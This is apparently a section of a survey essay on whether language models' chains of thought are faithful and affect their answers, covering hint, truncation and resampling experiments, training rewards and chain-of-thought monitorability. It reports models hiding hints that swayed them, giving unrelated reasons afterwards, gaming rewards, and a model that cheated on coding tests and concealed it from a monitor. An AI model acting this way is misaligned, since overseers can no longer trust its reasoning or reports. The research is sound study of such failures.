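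These chains averaged four sentences, and the model had not been trained with the long reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model. The tests also apply to longer chains, but the percentages may differ.

### Planting a hint

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the hint appears in the chain. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that reasoning models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Outcome training at first made the models disclose hints more often, but the rate levelled off well short of full disclosure. One would expect this when a right answer receives the same reward whether or not the chain gives the reason for it.

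Hint tests and cutting tests measure different things. A hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. The chain leaves out the hint, but the answer still depends on the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) checks for such cases by replacing each chain that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful by this second test. The paper therefore argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But the omission is still serious for someone who wants to know why the model answered B.

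Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the hint in the chain instead of the question. They chose 50 requests for lists that nearly always include the same item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's chain telling it to leave that item out, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (political groups had misused Einstein's name). When the item disappeared, they asked the model why. The table gives percentages.

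| Model | Lists with the item, no hint | With an absurd hint | With a plausible hint | Admitted the absurd reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The experiment is strong evidence that text in the chain can control the answer, even in large reasoning models. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chains, because the inserted sentence was a direct instruction and these lists have no single right answer. Even if a model follows such an instruction, its answer to an easy algebra problem may not depend on the steps it writes, because it can solve the problem without them.

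The last two columns suggest that a model's explanations are unreliable when requested afterwards. When asked about Einstein, the models often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. A response counted as disclosure only if it stated the inserted reason and accepted it as the model's own, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher.

### Which sentences matter most

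An answer can depend mainly on a small part of the chain. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the most influential sentences in chains from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They first made the model answer 100 times immediately after each sentence, and measured how much each new sentence changed the distribution of answers. By this measure, calculations had the most influence.

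This method can miss a sentence whose effect comes later. Suppose a model finding the sum of the primes below 20 writes, "I'll list the primes and then add them." If it has to answer at that point, it may do no better than before. The probability that it answers 77 jumps only after the addition, so the method gives the addition all the credit, even though the addition was almost certain to follow once the model had settled on this plan.

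Bogdan and colleagues therefore also let the model continue reasoning from each point, again 100 times. They compared continuations that kept the original sentence with continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning:

counterfactual importance = D_KL[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) ]

D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By this measure, planning sentences and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. A sentence that leads the model to recheck the leading digit can change the answer, while the arithmetic that follows is routine.

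The main results come from 20 chains for 10 problems, each of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Choosing these problems makes influential sentences easier to find, since no sentence can raise the model's chance of solving a problem it always solves.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied where in the chain the answer settles by making three open-weight models answer after every sentence. The models' confidence usually jumped at one sentence and then stayed high. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump came after 43–68% of the chain's tokens in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and after only 13–23% in gemma-4-26B. Much of the text after the jump was hedging and rechecking.

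The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for the 2025 AIME. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut off the rest of the chain, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed half of the numbers instead, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

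Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after the jump has little or no influence. But changing half of the numbers in that text altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still reading it when it answered. Errors in the later text can therefore do harm, even though the text seems to add little when it is correct.

The pattern also depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports tests that cut reasoning short in eight open-weight models on seven benchmarks. In these tests, late steps were often padding when the answer was simple and settled early, but on tasks that needed more computation, cutting at a similar step removed useful work.

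### A chain that is needed and steps that are replaceable

Reading a chain is not enough to find its influential steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences from the same chain for a geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that the problem setup may contain an error and decides to check again. In the second, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. The first sentence had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

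Du and colleagues measured these effects by sampling 50 continuations from each step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Few steps met this definition. Nearly every response to an AIME problem contained at least one when Qwen3 models ran without their longer thinking mode, but many responses to easier problems contained none. Language models acting as judges found these steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but still missed much of what the sampling showed. Training a judge helped a great deal on responses with wrong final answers, but much less on those with right ones.

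The same experiments compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, 61% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues infer that thinking mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts to write. I think the data support a weaker claim. Every sampled continuation included new reasoning, so a high chance of success at the first step shows only that the model will probably reason its way to the right answer, not that it could answer without reasoning.

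Suppose a model adds eight two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time when it writes out the steps and 5% of the time when it answers directly. If it continues from any point in a correct chain, it still succeeds 99% of the time, so no single step counts as consequential. The model needs the chain as a whole, but it could replace any one step with an equally good one.

Cutting the chain of thought and forcing an answer is therefore a better test of whether a model needs written reasoning than sampling new continuations, which is better for finding which choices within the reasoning decided the outcome.

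### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned the cutting test into a score that they could track during training. Let p_k be the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens of the chain, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions over whether the model gives this answer or some other answer. The probability of this answer is p_k in one distribution and p_T in the other. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. The table applies the formula to three invented chains, each cut at ten evenly spaced points. It uses base-2 logarithms, so the divergence lies between 0 and 1.

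| When the answer settles | Probability of the answer at the ten cuts | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chain | 0.95 at all ten | 0 |
| Halfway through | 0.05 at five, then 0.95 at five | 0.36 |
| Near the end | 0.05 at eight, then 0.95 at two | 0.57 |

The score depends on when the answer stops changing as well as on whether the answer needs the chain. If the third model spent another ten sections checking its result, its score would fall to 0.29, although the answer would depend on the same calculation. A low score can therefore mean that the model reached its answer early and kept writing. If the second model put ten sections of filler before its calculation, its score would rise to 0.54, so a high score doesn't prove that most of the chain was useful.

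The second score concerns the reader. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it:

sufficiency = 1 if the reader gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

If the reader doesn't need the question, the chain must contain enough information on its own. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is lenient. A chain may skip steps that the reader can fill in, and the formula doesn't require the shared answer to be correct.

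The two scores can differ. If the model ignores a clear derivation, the derivation is sufficient but has no causal importance. The reverse can happen when the model relies on a few notes that are too cryptic to be sufficient.

### What outcome training does to both scores

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 generated tasks, including geometry, ciphers, matrix operations and small logic puzzles. Each run covered one task and used GRPO, 20,000 examples and chains of up to 1,024 tokens. Causal importance fell on the 19 tasks already mentioned, and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the chain made almost no difference on those tasks.

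The scores before training partly predicted the scores afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Outcome training thus tended to preserve high scores where the model already had them and rarely produced them elsewhere.

To test whether the model needed to write a chain, the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write a chain was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where either score was high, the model trained to write a chain was 18 points more accurate.

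This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on interrupting a model in an unfamiliar way. It also explains much of the drop, since the answer part of the update alone could raise accuracy on many of these tasks.

Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Among tasks with smaller gains in accuracy, sufficiency fell on 63%. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57) but had no clear relation to gains in causal importance (0.17).

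Results looked much better on harder mathematics. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, the same training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems are difficult to answer without intermediate steps, so the reward favoured chains whose steps helped produce the answer.

Neither score checks whether the reasoning is true. Yu and colleagues print a chain that the model wrote after the MATH training, when it had to find the area enclosed by y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with area 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculates an area of 4.5 and gets the reward.

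The pattern varied among the other models trained on the 40 tasks. Low scores were most common with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sufficiency generally rose with 7 billion parameters, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced the most extreme case. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its entire chain was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

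### Expert chains and extra rewards

Yu and colleagues tested whether examples could teach the model the missing habits. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini, training it to imitate the chains but not the answers. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

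| Expert chains | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples had a lasting effect, and causal importance increased little beyond 64 examples. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert chains and finished between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The examples provided both a workable method from a stronger model and a style of writing, and the experiment did not separate their effects. Repeating it with orderly but incorrect chains, like those in the earlier tests with corrupted examples, would show how much the content mattered.

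The researchers also added each score to the reward for a right answer, with equal weight:

reward = outcome reward + sufficiency, or reward = outcome reward + causal importance

Rewarding either causal importance or sufficiency generally raised the other score too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy also stayed about the same in three further runs that rewarded causal importance. The researchers did not repeat the sufficiency runs because every rollout required paid calls to the reader model.

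A model can exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into the chain. If a chain begins by restating "91a + 101 = 2103", the reader can solve for a without seeing the question, even if the model adds no reasoning. To check for this, Yu and colleagues deleted the answer and every paraphrase of the question from the trained models' chains, then scored them again. Sufficiency still rose, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

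The extra rewards made the model write more definite steps and calculations, but on tasks that it could hardly solve, many of those steps were still wrong. Yu and colleagues report that the rewards did not reliably raise accuracy on such tasks. In one printed example, the model has to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the causal importance reward, it states that a list must begin with 0, writes a list beginning with 992, and concludes that the answer is 557. In another example, a base-16 arithmetic problem, the model trained with the sufficiency reward calculates one number and then gives a completely different one as its answer.

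### Vestigial reasoning

One explanation for chains that a model writes but doesn't use is that they are vestigial, like an organ that has lost its function. GRPO credits all the text in a correct response, including text that didn't help produce the answer. If the model later learns to answer directly from the question, this reward doesn't push it to stop writing that text.

Suppose a model is learning to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule that approves only applicants with a negative income. A chain that mentions income will probably favour high earners and lead to the wrong decision. A chain about the applicant's job does better only because it avoids this mistake, so training makes it more common. It can remain common after the model has learned the real rule, even though it never explains a decision. When experimenters made a trained loan model answer without a chain,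 it gave similar answers and lost only a little accuracy.

An idle phrase, like the digression in the primes example, gets zero credit on average. Training systematically favours such a phrase only if it tends to accompany something useful or replace something worse. So the argument is too broad as it is sometimes put, with training favouring any text that happens to come before right answers.

The results from Yu and colleagues support part of the argument. On 19 tasks, the answers came to depend less on the chain while the model kept writing one, which is consistent with a loss of function. On many other tasks, the chain had little causal importance from the start, so it had little function to lose. The model probably wrote it out of habit from earlier instruction training.

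The prediction that useless text survives fits the results less well. On tasks where the scores collapsed, the chains often shrank to a general plan or a single sentence, and in the futoshiki case to a placeholder, so something was removing useless text. GRPO's division by response length may be one cause, since it favours short correct responses. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because the researchers got very similar chains on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which drops that division.

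Models that reason at length write a lot of text after their answer has settled, but calling this text vestigial may be premature. A second check that corrects the answer on five questions out of 100 and changes nothing on the other 95 will earn more reward than no check, even though it looks useless in most chains. To distinguish such a check from a vestigial passage, a researcher could delete the same kind of passage at several stages of training. Deleting a vestigial passage should affect accuracy early in training but not at the end.

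### Evidence from larger models

Results from small models on short puzzles are a poor guide to how a large model works on a problem that takes people hours. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that language models can do complex, many-step reasoning only if they write it down. If so, the answer to a sufficiently hard problem would have to depend on the chain. The improvement on hard MATH problems fits this argument.

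However, which tasks require written steps changes as models improve. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the larger models that depended less on their chains could do more unaided, and OpenAI's researchers have found that newer models can solve more hard tasks without detailed written steps. A test on one generation of models may therefore overstate how much the next generation needs its chains.

Most monitoring studies on frontier models, including OpenAI's, test what a reader can learn from the chain, not whether the answer depends on it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade whether a person could follow the chain and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Several frontier models' chains received high grades on difficult benchmarks. The second grade resembles sufficiency,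 but neither grade involves changing the chain, so a complete explanation written after the model had settled on its answer could also score well. Such an explanation could still help a monitor, for example by mentioning a plan to cheat.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to strengthen the link between chain and output in larger models. For each question, the model writes a group of chains, each with its own output. The reward for a chain is

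(1/output length) × [ log p(output | question, its own chain) − log(average of p(output | question, chain) over the group) ]

If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three other chains, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward is zero, because the chain made no difference. This reward doesn't depend on whether the output is right, unlike the rewards based on a reference answer.

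A model could raise this reward by using odd words in the chain as a private code for the output. Anwar and colleagues discouraged this by penalizing the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. They then used Du and colleagues' sampling method to count chains with at least one passage that changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

| Model and questions | Chains with such a passage, before | After | Sentences per chain, before | After |
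|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, graduate-level science | 41.9% | 45.5% | 71 | 115 |
| The same model, previously trained to shorten its chains | 37.4% | 41.9% | 24 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgments | 15.0% | 18.0% | 33 | 61 |
| The same, with a cue favouring one answer | 24.0% | 32.0% | 35 | 78 |

All four shares rose, but the margins of error overlap widely, and a longer chain has more places for an influential passage to occur. Influential passages became more frequent relative to length only in the model with shortened chains. These results are weak evidence that the reward made answers depend more on their chains.

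A separate experiment gives better evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. Anwar and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor. After training with the new reward, the model cheated in 27% of solutions, down from 86%, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, up from 1%. The researchers then had one version of the model write code from the other's reasoning chains, and found that most of the gain in correct solutions came from the new chains. Given the same chain, the two versions wrote code of similar quality, so the model could already write correct code from a suitable chain before the new training.

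Outsiders can run such experiments only on open-weight models, because cutting or swapping a chain requires reading the raw text and putting altered text back. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models for this reason.
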